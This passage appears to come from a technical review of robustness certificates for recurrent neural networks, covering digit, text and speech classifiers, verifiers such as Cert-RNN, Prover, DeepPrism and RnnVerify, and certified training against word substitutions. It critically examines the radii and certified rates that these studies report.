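Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a certified radius of 0.0190 is about 5 of the 255 steps of grey in a digital image. The attack on the same network needs about 65 steps, 13 times as many. The smallest perturbation that fools the network lies, on average, between these two figures. For the plain network with 14 frames and 32 units, the attack needs a perturbation nearly 35 times the certified radius.

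Ko and colleagues observe that the certified radius generally shrinks as the number of frames grows. The attack distances suggest that this is due more to looser bounds than to greater fragility. In the plain 32-unit network, going from 4 to 14 frames cuts the L-infinity radius by more than half, but the attack distance rises slightly.

Under L2, the certified and attack figures both fall, but they are per-frame figures, and the total change is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of frames. Between 4 and 14 frames, the certified total falls from 0.41 to 0.18, while the attack total goes from 2.75 to 2.84. The same correction under L1 gives the same pattern. The attack results give no sign that the networks become twice as easy to fool, although an attack could get weaker on longer sequences and hide some fragility.

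The effect of width is easier to accept because, in the plain networks with four frames, going from 32 to 128 units raises both the certified radius and the attack distance under all three measures. These are lower and upper bounds on the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, so the true value probably rises too.

Ko and colleagues report a third figure, CLEVER-RNN, which estimates the smallest harmful perturbation. It is not a proven bound, so unlike a sound verifier's result, it can be too high. To compute it, they estimate the steepest rate at which the margin could change with each frame, then divide the margin at the original input by the sum of these rates. With a margin of 2 and rates of 5 and 3, the estimate is 0.25. They note that the estimates are close to the attack distances, but in five of the twelve networks the mean L1 estimate is above the mean attack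 distance (1.93 against 1.63 for the plain network with 14 frames and 32 units). The distance of a successful attack is an upper limit on the smallest harmful perturbation, so if both means cover the same inputs, the estimate is too high in those cases.

### Cert-RNN's radii for digits

Du and colleagues drew 1,000 correctly classified test inputs at random for each test, repeated each experiment five times and reported the mean. They let only one frame move, on the grounds that attackers try to change as few words or pixels as possible. (They also ran a small test in which all frames move, and another on networks trained to resist attack.)

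They name the pen-stroke version of MNIST as their source of digits. However, they describe each digit as 28 × 28 pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and they count 392 numbers per frame when there are two frames. The radii therefore appear to be in units of pixel brightness. These are the means that Cert-RNN certified:

| Frames | Plain, 32 units | Plain, 64 units | LSTM, 32 units | LSTM, 64 units | LSTM, 128 units |
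|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 0.0187 | 0.0178 | 0.0184 |
| 2 | 0.0157 | 0.0152 | 0.0176 | 0.0167 | 0.0143 |
| 4 | 0.0222 | 0.0056 | 0.0095 | 0.0092 | – |
| 7 | 0.0037 | 0.0018 | 0.0056 | – | – |
| 14 | 0.0270 | 0.0166 | – | – | – |

From these results, Du and colleagues conclude that LSTMs with fewer frames are more robust, that networks with fewer hidden units are more robust, and that plain networks have larger radii than LSTMs on the same data. The first conclusion fits the LSTM columns but doesn't extend to plain networks, where the radius at 14 frames is more than seven times the radius at 7 frames for both widths. Increasing the number of frames gives the verifier more updates to bound, but it also reduces the number of pixels the attacker may alter, from all 784 with one frame to 112 with seven.

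The conclusion about plain networks and LSTMs does not hold for the digits. The table has five pairs of a plain network and an LSTM with the same numbers of frames and units, and the LSTM has the larger radius in every pair except the one with 4 frames and 32 units.

Du and colleagues suspect that widening a network with extra units enlarges its attack surface and makes it generalize less well. Their plain networks with 64 units have smaller radii than those with 32, but Ko and colleagues found the opposite. The studies' different perturbation sets cannot fully explain the disagreement, because one-frame radii should be at least as large as all-frame radii. When Du and colleagues ran POPQORN on their plain network with 4 frames and 64 units, the mean one-frame radius was 0.0034, while Ko and colleagues had published an all-frame mean of 0.0219 for a network of the same description. The trained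 weights, or some detail of the training, must account for much of the difference. A radius belongs to one trained network, and a handful of networks per study is weak evidence for a rule about architecture.

### Radii for reviews, comments and web addresses

The other tasks use text. Du and colleagues trained one plain network and one LSTM, each with 32 hidden units, on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, on toxic and harmless online comments, and on malicious and harmless web addresses. They represented each word in the reviews and comments with a 100-coordinate vector from GloVe, a published collection of word vectors. In the web addresses, each character is a frame with its own vector. Standard deviations are in brackets.

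| Task | Mean length of test texts | Plain network: accuracy | Plain network: mean radius | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 22 words | 76% | 0.0207 (0.0098) | 82% | 0.0080 (0.0026) |
| Toxic comments | 34 words | 90% | 0.0332 (0.0243) | 93% | 0.0117 (0.0068) |
| Web addresses | 48 characters | 94% | 0.0361 (0.0203) | 98% | 0.0097 (0.0044) |

In these comparisons, the plain network always has the larger certified radius, by a factor of 2.6 on reviews and 3.7 on web addresses. An engineer choosing between the two review classifiers might conclude that the LSTM is six points more accurate but less than half as robust.

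The LSTM's smaller certified radius on text may not mean that it is more fragile than the plain network. Du and colleagues suspect that loose bounds on the LSTM's products are responsible, and some of their numbers fit this explanation. The ratio between the two networks' radii increases with the length of the text, and on digits, where no matched pair has more than seven steps, the LSTM usually has the larger radius. But the tasks differ in much more than length, and an LSTM that really is more fragile on long sequences would produce the same pattern. Attack distances on the same reviews would help, as they did for Ko and colleagues' digits. If attacks on the LSTM needed changes as large as attacks on the plain network did, the smaller radius would seem to come from loose bounds.

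The two means may not cover the same reviews, because each network's sample contains only inputs it classifies correctly. The LSTM correctly classifies some reviews that the plain network misclassifies. These reviews may well be closer to the decision boundary, and including them would lower the LSTM's mean.

### What a ball around a word vector contains

The LSTM's radius on film reviews means that, for a typical review, each of the 100 coordinates of any one word's vector can change by up to 0.0080 without changing the classification. The vector can therefore move a straight-line distance of at most 0.080. Whether this protects the classifier against someone who edits a review depends on how far apart the word vectors are, and Du and colleagues don't report those distances.

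A word that GloVe lacks gets a random vector, with each coordinate drawn uniformly from between −0.1 and 0.1. Two such words have about an 8% chance of differing by no more than 0.0080 in a given coordinate. To lie in each other's ball, they must be this close in all 100 coordinates, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹¹. Even at the plain network's larger radius of 0.0207, the probability is only about 2 × 10⁻⁷¹. So, for these words at least, the ball around one almost certainly contains none of the others.

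Trained vectors are not random, and words with similar meanings lie closer together than unrelated ones. The test is the same, though. Let $v_w$ be the vector of word $w$, and let

$$\delta(w) = \min_{w' \ne w}\|v_w - v_{w'}\|_\infty$$

be the distance to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary. If the certified radius is smaller than $\delta(w)$, then the only text in the perturbation set is the original text.

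A certificate against small changes to word vectors does not replace one against word substitution. Du and colleagues defend their choice to perturb the vectors by saying that an attacker who can alter them directly is the strongest adversary, and they leave word substitution to later work. But that attacker is stronger only inside the certified ball, where they can reach every point. Replacing "good" with "fine" may move the vector far outside it, where the certificate guarantees nothing.

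A small certified radius still has some use. Rounding the coordinates of one word's vector to two decimal places changes each by at most 0.005. This is within a radius of 0.0080, so the certificate shows that the rounding cannot change the classifier's answer. The radius also measures how steeply the classifier's scores can change around an input, which may interest someone who wants to train a smoother classifier.

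The size of the radius also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying every word vector by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten leaves the network's answer to every text unchanged, but makes its true safe radius ten times larger. The plain networks have a larger radius on web addresses (0.0361) than on film reviews (0.0207), but this doesn't show that the address classifier is more robust, because its character vectors have their own scale. Comparisons with the radius on digits have the same problem. Dividing each radius by the typical distance between neighbouring vectors would remove the effect of scale, though it still wouldn't produce a guarantee about words.

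### The claim about volume

Du and colleagues' comparison of verifiers inflates the difference in a different way, by converting radii to volumes. On the plain network with two frames and 32 units, Cert-RNN's mean radius is 1.86 times POPQORN's (0.0157 against 0.0084). Since each frame has 392 pixels, they conclude that the volume Cert-RNN certifies is $1.86^{392}$ times as large, about 4 followed by 105 zeros.

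The geometry is correct for a single input. An L-infinity ball is a cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon$, so in 392 dimensions its volume is proportional to the 392nd power of the radius. But 1.86 is a ratio between two averages and may not hold for any single input. For example, two inputs with radius ratios of 1.5 and 2.2 average 1.85, but their volume ratios are about $10^{69}$ and $10^{134}$, and the volume ratio calculated from the average matches neither. Raising the ratio to the 392nd power also magnifies rounding errors. Increasing the mean radius from 0.0157 to 0.0158, one unit in the last printed decimal, multiplies the volume by 12.

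Volume is also the wrong measure of protection. Attackers look for the nearest point that works instead of picking points from the frame at random, so protection depends on the radius. Cert-RNN certifies changes of about four grey levels per pixel and POPQORN about two. Du and colleagues give a more useful comparison for the same network. At a radius of 0.01, Cert-RNN certifies about 75% of the inputs and POPQORN about 25%, which is a considerable improvement.

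### Ranking strokes and words by their radii

Both studies also use the radii of individual frames to find the parts of an input that matter most to the answer. The idea is that if a word's vector can change only slightly before the certificate fails, the answer probably depends on that word.

Ko and colleagues first tested LSTMs that read digits as pen strokes, computing an L2 radius for each point while holding the others fixed. In their example of a 1, the starting point has a fairly large radius, and they reason that where a person begins to write has little to do with which digit it is. In their example of a 4, two points near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second have small radii, and these points do more to determine the shape. Later points generally have larger radii than earlier ones. They attribute this to the points being recorded as displacements, which gives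 early points more influence on the overall shape.

They then did the same for words, with LSTMs that sort questions by the kind of answer they ask for, and marked the three words with the smallest radii. These include "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location. Du and colleagues present five toxic comments in the same way, using their LSTM for detecting such comments. In all five, an insulting or accusing word has the smallest radius or ties for it: "stupid", "idiot" (twice), "hypocrisy", and "loser" tied with "mental". They found no words that stood out in harmless comments. They chose the five toxic comments as representative examples and had no labels to score the rankings against, so the results are encouraging but only illustrative.

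The radii also tend to increase from the start of a comment to its end. In the comment that begins "this is a stupid idea", they rise from 0.0183 for the first word to 0.0564 for the last. "Junk", which comes late and is plainly part of the abuse, has a radius of 0.0334, almost twice that of "this". The word "is" occurs three times, with radii of 0.0188, 0.0320 and 0.0334. Its vector is identical each time, so the difference must come from its position and its neighbours. The trend appears in all five comments, although in another one the radius drops back to 0.0217 for the final word, "hearing".

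Ko and colleagues' explanation for strokes can't account for the smaller radii of early words, because word vectors are not displacements and changing one doesn't change the later ones. Loose bounds can account for them, because a change to an early word passes through more updates, each of which adds relaxation error. The verifier would therefore tend to give early words smaller radii even if the network were equally sensitive to every word. The LSTM's output may also reach "toxic" early in a comment, after which later words have little effect on it.

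The differences at the top of a ranking are also small. "Stupid" has a radius of 0.0178, and "this" and "idea" both have 0.0183. The printed radii for these comments move in steps of about 0.0005, so "stupid" is first by a single step. Even a larger lead would not prove that the order is right. Suppose one word is safe up to 0.05 but certified only to 0.02, and another is safe up to 0.03 and certified to 0.025. The first has the smaller certified radius even though the network is less sensitive to it. Attacking each word separately would show which orderings hold. If the smallest change that succeeds on "this" is much larger than the smallest that succeeds on "junk", the ranking by certified radius has the two words in the wrong order.

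## Studies that report the share of speech recordings certified

Studies of speech usually fix the loudness of the perturbation and report a certified rate, which is the share of recordings certified as safe from perturbations of that loudness. An average radius does not show this share.

All the recurrent networks in these studies are classifiers, which label a whole input as one of ten digits, one of 35 command words, or one of 20 speakers. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a transcription system, in which the network produces a series of probability distributions over letters and a decoder turns them into text. The certified rates below don't apply to transcription systems, for which the existing certificates rely on random sampling.

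### From decibels to sample values

Ryou and colleagues set $\varepsilon$, the largest change to any sample of the raw waveform, relative to the recording's peak $P$. At a level of $D$ decibels,

$$\varepsilon = P \times 10^{D/20}.$$

A drop of 20 dB divides the amplitude by 10, and a drop of 10 dB divides it by about 3.2. The common 16-bit format stores each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. For a recording that peaks at the top of this range, the levels convert as follows.

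| Level | Share of the peak | Size in 16-bit steps |
|---|---|---|
| −31 dB | 2.8% | 923 |
| −70 dB | 0.032% | 10.4 |
| −80 dB | 0.010% | 3.3 |
| −90 dB | 0.0032% | 1.04 |
| −100 dB | 0.0010% | 0.33 |
| −110 dB | 0.00032% | 0.10 |

At −100 dB, the perturbation is at most a third of a 16-bit step. Since 16-bit samples change only in whole steps, the perturbation set contains no 16-bit recording except the original. Similarly, a small ball around a word vector may contain no other word. At −90 dB, the set contains other 16-bit recordings only if the original peaks above 97% of full scale. This threshold falls to 31% at −80 dB and 10% at −70 dB.

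Certificates at the quietest levels still cover values between the steps, which can arise when software decodes compressed audio or changes the sampling rate, but the range they cover is very small. Rounding a waveform to 16 bits can move a sample by half a step, which is −96 dB for a recording that peaks at full scale. A certificate at −100 dB therefore does not guarantee that rounding alone will leave the network's answer unchanged.

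The recording's peak sets the maximum perturbation for the whole recording, so the perturbation can be louder relative to quiet passages. If a consonant is 40 dB quieter than the loudest vowel, a perturbation at −80 dB relative to the peak is only 40 dB below the consonant.

### Bounding the square and the logarithm

Ryou and colleagues group the preprocessing steps so that Prover needs relaxations for only two of them, the square and the logarithm. They combine the other steps into two matrices, which Prover handles exactly. The first matrix covers everything before the squaring, including the Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency is present. The transform normally produces complex numbers, so they compute the real and imaginary parts separately. The second matrix adds the squared real and imaginary parts for each frequency and applies the Mel filters, which are triangular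 and sum the power in each frequency band.

For a number $y$ between $l$ and $u$, the upper line usually joins the ends of the curve $y^2$, and the lower line touches the curve at the midpoint:

$$(u+l)y - \left(\frac{u+l}{2}\right)^2 \le y^2 \le (u+l)y - ul.$$

The lines are parallel, and the gap between them is $(u-l)^2/4$. For a range of 2 to 4, they are $6y - 9$ and $6y - 8$. Doubling the width of the range quadruples the gap.

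The lower line can fall below zero, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. For a range of 1 to 4, the line is $5y - 6.25$, which equals −1.25 at $y = 1$. Prover then uses a flatter line that touches the curve near $y = 2l$ and stays just above zero at $y = l$. Here it is almost exactly $4y - 4$. The flatter line is less precise at the other end of the range, where the true square is 16, the midpoint line gives 13.75 and the flatter line gives 12. If the range of $y$ includes zero, the lower line is 0.

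For the logarithm of a band's power $p$, also between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$, the bounds are

$$\log l + \frac{p-l}{u-l}\log\frac{u}{l} \;\le\; \log p \;\le\; \frac{2p}{u+l} - 1 + \log\frac{u+l}{2}.$$

The upper line is the tangent at the midpoint. (Ryou and colleagues describe it as parallel to the lower line, but the formula they print is the tangent. A parallel line through the curve's midpoint would cut through the curve and be unsound.)

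Here the gap depends on the ratio of $u$ to $l$. The lines are up to 0.19 apart for powers between 1 and 3, but at most about 0.005 apart between 9 and 11, a range of the same width. The verifier therefore loses the most precision in quiet bands and moments. A perturbation limited to $\varepsilon$ per sample can contain a steady tone of amplitude up to $4\varepsilon/\pi$, or about $1.27\varepsilon$, so it can cancel any fainter tone completely. If the lower bound on a band's power reaches zero, the formula gives no finite lower bound on the logarithm.

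### How much the preprocessing bounds matter

A simpler verifier could keep only a separate range for each square and each logarithm. As with intervals inside the network, this loses precision because many of these numbers depend on the same samples. Ryou and colleagues measured the effect on the Free Spoken Digit Dataset (FSDD), which contains digits spoken by six people. Their classifier has a layer of 40 ReLU units followed by two LSTM layers of 32 units each, and it recognises 83.6% of the digits correctly. They ran Prover on the first 100 recordings that the classifier got right, using a single best-fit plane for each bound inside the LSTM instead of the learned mix of planes.

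| Level | Certified with linear preprocessing bounds | Certified with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| −90 dB | 86% | 61% |
| −80 dB | 70% | 20% |

Both columns describe the same network, so at least 25 of the 100 recordings at −90 dB and at least 50 at −80 dB are robust even though the interval version cannot prove it. Someone who saw only the interval results might conclude that four in five recordings are not robust to a perturbation of three 16-bit steps.

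The learned mix of planes helps most with louder perturbations. At −70 dB it certifies about twice as many recordings as the single planes do. It also takes longer as the perturbation grows, because the optimizer needs more rounds to find a proof.

### Spoken commands

The Google Speech Commands dataset (GSC) is harder, with 35 words instead of ten digits. Ryou and colleagues reduced its recordings from 16,000 to 8,000 samples a second and used windows of 1,024 samples, or 128 milliseconds. The classifier has a layer of 50 ReLU units and two LSTM layers of 50 units each. It classifies 80% of recordings correctly. With the learned mix of planes, Prover certified 75% of the correctly classified recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB.

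These levels are far below those in the digit tests. The perturbation at −110 dB has a tenth of the amplitude of the one at −90 dB, yet the certified rate is lower than the 86% that the weaker version of Prover reached on digits. Ryou and colleagues point to the number of labels, since the verifier must prove 34 margins for each command and only nine for each digit. That is plausible, because one failed margin prevents a certificate. But the command network also has wider layers, longer windows and different training data, and Ryou and colleagues did not vary these one at a time.

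The statement about 16-bit files may not hold exactly after resampling, which mixes neighbouring samples. A one-step edit to the original file may become a smaller change in the signal that the verifier perturbs, so a −100 dB perturbation set might include a few edited files, though they would differ very little from the original.

A result of 46% from 100 recordings, as in the digit tests, has a 95% margin of sampling error of about ten percentage points. The digit tests used the first 100 recordings, so their results also depend on the order of the files. If the files are sorted by digit or by speaker, the sample covers less variety than a random one.

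### Newer results on the same recordings

In 2025, Lin and colleagues tested their LSTM verifier, DeepPrism, on both datasets. It chooses the upper and lower planes for each product as a pair, whereas Prover chooses them separately. It can also divide the rectangle under each surface into smaller regions, fit planes for each region and mix them by gradient descent, as Prover does with its triangles. These are the percentages DeepPrism certified with four triangles and with 16 rectangles:

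| Level | Commands, 4 triangles | Commands, 16 rectangles | Digits, 4 triangles | Digits, 16 rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 dB | 52 | 67 | 97 | 97 |
| −95 dB | 44 | 52 | 95 | 95 |
| −90 dB | 27 | 30 | 89 | 91 |
| −85 dB | 15 | 23 | 86 | 89 |
| −80 dB | 4 | 6 | 78 | 85 |

It is unclear which recordings these percentages are based on. For images, Lin and colleagues say they draw 100 test samples at random, skip those the network misclassifies, and report the number certified out of 100, which would be certified accuracy. But on spoken digits, a network with 83.6% accuracy could hardly reach a certified accuracy of 97%. When Lin and colleagues ran Prover with single planes on the digits, it certified 86% at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB, the same percentages Ryou and colleagues had reported. They probably used the same network and the same 100 correctly classified recordings, in which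 case the figures for digits are certified rates.

If so, the share of these recordings that researchers can prove robust at −80 dB has risen from 20% with interval preprocessing to 70% with Prover's single planes and 85% with DeepPrism's 16 rectangles, without any change to the classifier. At −80 dB, DeepPrism takes 292 seconds with 16 rectangles, compared with 21 seconds with single planes.

Dividing the region does not always help. At −100 dB on commands, DeepPrism certifies 46% with single planes but only 31% when it splits each rectangle into two triangles. The mix includes the plane for the whole rectangle, so it could reproduce the single-plane result by putting all its weight on that plane. The lower rate suggests that gradient descent sometimes stops before it finds a good mix. Lin and colleagues nevertheless write that multiple planes outperform single planes in all their models.

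On spoken commands, the share of recordings certified falls to 6% at −80 dB, even in the tightest of these results. It is unknown whether the other 94% are fragile or just hard to certify. Lin and Hong's more recent verifier doesn't help settle this, because they tested it on images and pen strokes.

### How loud are published attacks?

Carlini and Wagner attacked a transcription system on 100 clips from Mozilla's Common Voice dataset and reported the size of each perturbation in decibels relative to the original waveform. According to lecture slides from KAIST, a South Korean university, the mean perturbation was −31 dB and the success rate was 100%. A perturbation at −31 dB has about 89 times the amplitude of one at −70 dB, the loudest level in Prover's digit tests, and about 2,800 times the amplitude of one at −100 dB.

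Speech classifiers might be vulnerable to perturbations much quieter than −31 dB. The attack makes a transcription system produce a phrase of the attacker's choice, which is harder than changing one label into any of 34 others. Longer target phrases are harder to produce, according to the KAIST slides. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the network and can feed the altered file directly into it, without a loudspeaker or microphone.

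Ko and colleagues attacked the image classifiers that they certified, but Ryou and colleagues report no such attack on their speech classifiers. Without one, Carlini and Wagner's published attack is mainly useful for judging the scale of the certified perturbations. Carlini and Wagner consider −31 dB quiet, while the certificates cover changes that a 16-bit file can barely represent or cannot represent at all.

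Decibels are also an imperfect guide to what people hear, as *Audio Adversarial Examples* acknowledges. A peak-based measure can give the same level to one altered sample and to a hiss throughout the recording.

### RnnVerify: bounds that hold at every step

Prover needs more computation for longer recordings, because it carries bounds through every time step. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, tried to avoid this growth. They set out to replace unrolling, which copies the network once per time step and verifies the result as one large network without recurrence. In the worst case, verification time grows exponentially with the size of that large network.

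The program RnnVerify uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the first step and stays true after every update. Suppose a network has one hidden number $h$, which starts at zero, and each update replaces it with $\text{ReLU}(h + x)$ for an input $x$ between −3 and 3. One invariant is that $h$ is at most $3(t-1)$ before step $t$. This holds at step 1 because $h$ is zero. If it holds at step $t$, the new value is at most $3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$, so it also holds at step $t+1$. After five steps, $h$ is therefore at most 15.

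RnnVerify generates a candidate upper and lower invariant of this form for each hidden number and uses Marabou, a verifier for networks without recurrence, to check that they hold. It then treats the stored values as ordinary inputs limited by the invariants and uses Marabou to check whether a wrong answer is possible. If it is not, the network is robust. If the invariants are too weak to prove this, RnnVerify tightens them and repeats the check, up to a set number of times. When several hidden numbers feed into one another, tightening the bound on one can invalidate the bound on another, so RnnVerify uses an optimizer to find bounds that can all hold at once.

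RnnVerify adds only one neuron, which represents time, to the network that Marabou checks, whatever the length of the sequence. On a small network with 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, which unrolls the network, had not finished after 24 hours.

The weakness is that the invariants are straight lines, so a bound can keep rising after the hidden number levels off. For example, if the update is $\text{ReLU}(0.5h + x)$ with the same inputs, $h$ can never exceed 6. But $h$ can reach 3 after the first update, so the bound must rise by at least 3 per step, and after 19 updates it allows a value of 57.

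Jacoby and colleagues tested six ReLU networks trained to recognise 20 speakers from the VCTK dataset. Each network has one or two recurrent layers, with two to eight hidden units in total, followed by five non-recurrent layers. They tested each network on 25 inputs at every length from 2 to 20 steps, for a total of 2,850 queries (6 × 25 × 19). RnnVerify proved robustness for 1,919 queries (67%) and was inconclusive on the other 931. The median query took 5.39 seconds and the slowest took 95 minutes.

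| Hidden units in the recurrent layers | Proved, all lengths (of 475) | Proved at 2 steps (of 25) | Proved at 20 steps (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 475 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 475 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 336 | 25 | 12 |
| 4 and 2 | 329 | 25 | 15 |
| 4 and 4 | 240 | 25 | 8 |
| 8 | 64 | 25 | 2 |

The two smallest networks account for half of the proofs, so the 67% depends heavily on which networks the researchers included. For the network with eight units in one layer, the number of proofs falls from 25 at two steps to 5 at three. Jacoby and colleagues attribute this to the invariants, which become looser over time while the hidden values typically do not grow much. The LSTMs in the speech-command tests have 50 units per layer. RnnVerify does not handle LSTMs, though its creators believe they could extend it to do so.

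The 67% comes from tests on 25 random points, not speech recordings. Each point has 40 coordinates and stays constant from step to step, unlike speech. The perturbation of up to 0.01 per coordinate, a size the researchers describe as arbitrary, applies directly to the points, so the proofs do not cover any preprocessing.

Each query also compares the winning speaker only with the runner-up. Suppose the top three scores are 5.0, 4.8 and 4.7. Even if the second score provably never overtakes the first, the third could if it is more sensitive to the input. With 20 speakers, 18 are left unchecked. A full certificate would have to cover them too, so the number of full certificates could be lower than 1,919.

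### Where the perturbation enters

A certificate's meaning depends on whether it applies to the waveform or to the numbers computed from it. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) examined this distinction in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, using a convolutional network, which has no recurrence, and certificates based on random sampling. They point out that a ball around a set of band energies does not correspond to any ball around the waveform, because the preprocessing is nonlinear and cannot be reversed.

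The choice between perturbing the band energies and perturbing the waveform can change which method appears better. On ESC-50, a dataset of environmental sounds, Park and colleagues certified 68.42% of clips when they perturbed the band energies and 65.53% when they perturbed the waveform. These figures concern different kinds of change, so the higher one is not evidence of greater robustness to noise at the microphone. On 12 classes from Speech Commands, the waveform figure was higher, at 92.10% compared with 91.59% for the band energies.

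Park and colleagues also calculate decibels differently from Ryou and colleagues. They compare the L2 radius with the L2 size of the whole clip, so the figure reflects total energy instead of the peak. The same radius of 0.007996 is 83.98 dB below a typical Speech Commands clip and 90.97 dB below a typical ESC-50 clip. Park and colleagues scale all clips to the same average power, so a five-second ESC-50 clip has five times the energy of a one-second speech clip, which accounts for the difference of about 7 dB.

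Converting between the two measures also requires the ratio of the clip's peak to its average level (the root mean square of its samples). For example, if the peak is ten times the average level and every sample changes by one hundred-thousandth of the peak, the perturbation is −100 dB on the peak-based scale and −80 dB on the energy-based scale.

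## Studies that certify sentiment classifiers against changed words

A small ball around a word vector may contain no other word, so some researchers instead list the word changes an attacker is allowed to make. A certificate then covers sentences that someone could type, but only those the listed changes can produce.

### Substitution sets

The substitution set of a word contains the word itself and every replacement an attacker may use for it. Suppose the review is "this film was really good", and the substitution sets allow two replacements for "film", three for "really" and one for "good". An attacker who may change any number of words has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 versions to choose from, counting the original. With a limit of one changed word there are 7 versions, and with a limit of two there are 18.

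The number of possible versions of a text multiplies with every word that has a replacement. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used film reviews from IMDB. Their lists of allowed replacements give a median of $10^{31}$ versions per review and a maximum of $10^{271}$. A review with 33 replaceable words and eight replacements for each already exceeds the median.

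To build the lists, they took up to eight of each word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to keep antonyms far apart. They then used a language model, which estimates how probable a text is, to remove replacements that made the surrounding words much less probable. They applied this filter only in testing, so the training lists were longer.

The lists of allowed substitutions are still rough. Attacks on one of the classifiers changed "beautiful movie" to "handsome movie", "catch phrases" to "captures phrases", and "ca n't wait till" to "could n't wait unless". Also, 24,389 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary have no neighbours, so the attacker can never change them.

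Jia and colleagues considered a simpler defence, assigning a word and all its neighbours the same vector. But because neighbours have neighbours of their own, this would give the same vector to 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### One box per word

Jia and colleagues draw a box around the vectors in each substitution set. For each coordinate, the box runs from the smallest value in the set to the largest. If "movie" has the value 0.10 in one coordinate and "film" has 0.15, the range is 0.10 to 0.15. The word vectors in every version of the review lie inside these boxes, so a single pass of interval arithmetic covers all $10^{31}$ combinations.

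The box also contains points that don't correspond to any word. If two words have the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), their box includes (1, 0). A classifier that makes mistakes only at such points classifies every permitted sentence correctly, but it gets no certificate. Interval bounds inside the network add further looseness.

Certified training reduces both kinds of looseness by making the bound part of what the network learns to lower. Let $f$ be the ordinary training loss on a review, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability, and let $u$ be the upper bound on that loss over all versions of the review. Training minimizes

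$$(1-\kappa)f + \kappa u,$$

with $\kappa$ rising from 0 to 0.8 for the IMDB networks. The bound comes from ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so gradient descent can lower it in the same way as any other loss. Jia and colleagues begin with boxes shrunk to single points and enlarge them gradually. When they used full-size boxes from the start, the certified accuracy of their LSTM on a development set fell from 62.5% to 43.7%.

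They also train a layer that transforms the word vectors before they draw the boxes, so the network can move neighbouring words into tighter boxes. With this layer, a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters along the text, reached 72.5% certified accuracy on the development set, compared with a best of 52.2% without it.

### Results on film reviews

Jia and colleagues trained a bag-of-words network, a CNN and a bidirectional LSTM. The bag-of-words network averages the word vectors and ignores their order, while the bidirectional LSTM uses one LSTM to process the text forwards and another to process it backwards. They attacked each network on 1,000 random test reviews with a genetic algorithm, which changes and combines a population of 60 altered reviews over 40 rounds. Each table cell gives accuracy under attack, followed by certified accuracy, in percent. Data augmentation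 adds four randomly altered copies of each training review.

| Training | Bag of words | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.6 / 0.8 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 6.9 / 0.0 |
| Data augmentation | 34.6 / 3.5 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 33.0 / 0.0 |
| Certified training | 70.5 / 68.9 | 75.0 / 74.2 | 64.7 / 63.0 |

The true robust accuracy of the LSTM with data augmentation could be anywhere from 0% to 33%. For the LSTM with certified training, it is between 63.0% and 64.7%, a range narrow enough to be useful.

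Certified accuracy is 11 points lower for this LSTM than for the CNN. Jia and colleagues suggest that recurrence may loosen the bounds. Looseness in the finished network can account for at most 1.7 of those points, because the LSTM classifies only 64.7% of the reviews correctly under attack, 1.7 points above its certified accuracy. Loose bounds may instead have lowered certified accuracy during training, by steering gradient descent away from some networks that are accurate and robust but that the verifier cannot certify.

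Certified training also lowers accuracy on unaltered text. The CNN's clean accuracy falls from 89% to 81%, so most of the reviews it fails to certify are ones it gets wrong anyway. Its accuracy on its training reviews is only 86%, lower than the normally trained CNN's accuracy on unseen reviews. Jia and colleagues give no clean accuracy for the LSTM, but other researchers who trained a bidirectional LSTM by their method measured 76.8%.

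Jia and colleagues designed a memory task to test whether an LSTM can be certified over many steps. The network reads three to ten words and must decide whether the last is the same as the first. The attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After certified training on 4,000 examples, an LSTM with 300 hidden units reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences.

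So interval bounds can work on recurrent networks, at least over ten steps. But this task is unusually favourable, because the words the attacker can change are irrelevant to the answer, so a network that ignores them becomes both more accurate and more robust. In a film review, the attacker can change words the network needs, such as "best" and "worst". IMDB reviews are also much longer, averaging more than 200 words.

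### ARC: deleted and repeated words

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) presents ARC, a verifier for LSTMs that can handle deleted words and limits such as "at most two substitutions". Boxes in fixed positions cannot express such limits, and they cannot represent a deleted word because every later word moves forward one place.

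Its user describes the attacker's options as rules. Each rule has a match function, which finds the text it applies to, a replace function, which lists the possible replacements, and a limit on how often it may be used. One rule might delete "to" or "the", and another might turn "movie" into "film" or "movies". If each may be used at most once, "to the movie" has nine versions, since there are three choices for the deletion (neither word, "to" or "the") and three for the last word. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2020) introduced this rule language earlier, to train networks that resist such changes.

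Many versions begin with the same words, and an LSTM's state depends only on what it has read so far, so ARC computes the state for a shared beginning once and reuses it. Let $H^S_{i,j}$ be the set of states the LSTM can be in after reading $i$ words of altered text that correspond to the first $j$ words of the original, when the attacker has made exactly the changes counted in $S$. Then

$$H^S_{i,j} = \{\text{LSTM}(x_j, h) : h \in H^S_{i-1,j-1}\} \;\cup\; \bigcup_k \{\text{LSTM}(z, h) : z \in f_k,\ h \in H^{S_{k\downarrow}}_{i-t_k,\,j-s_k}\}.$$

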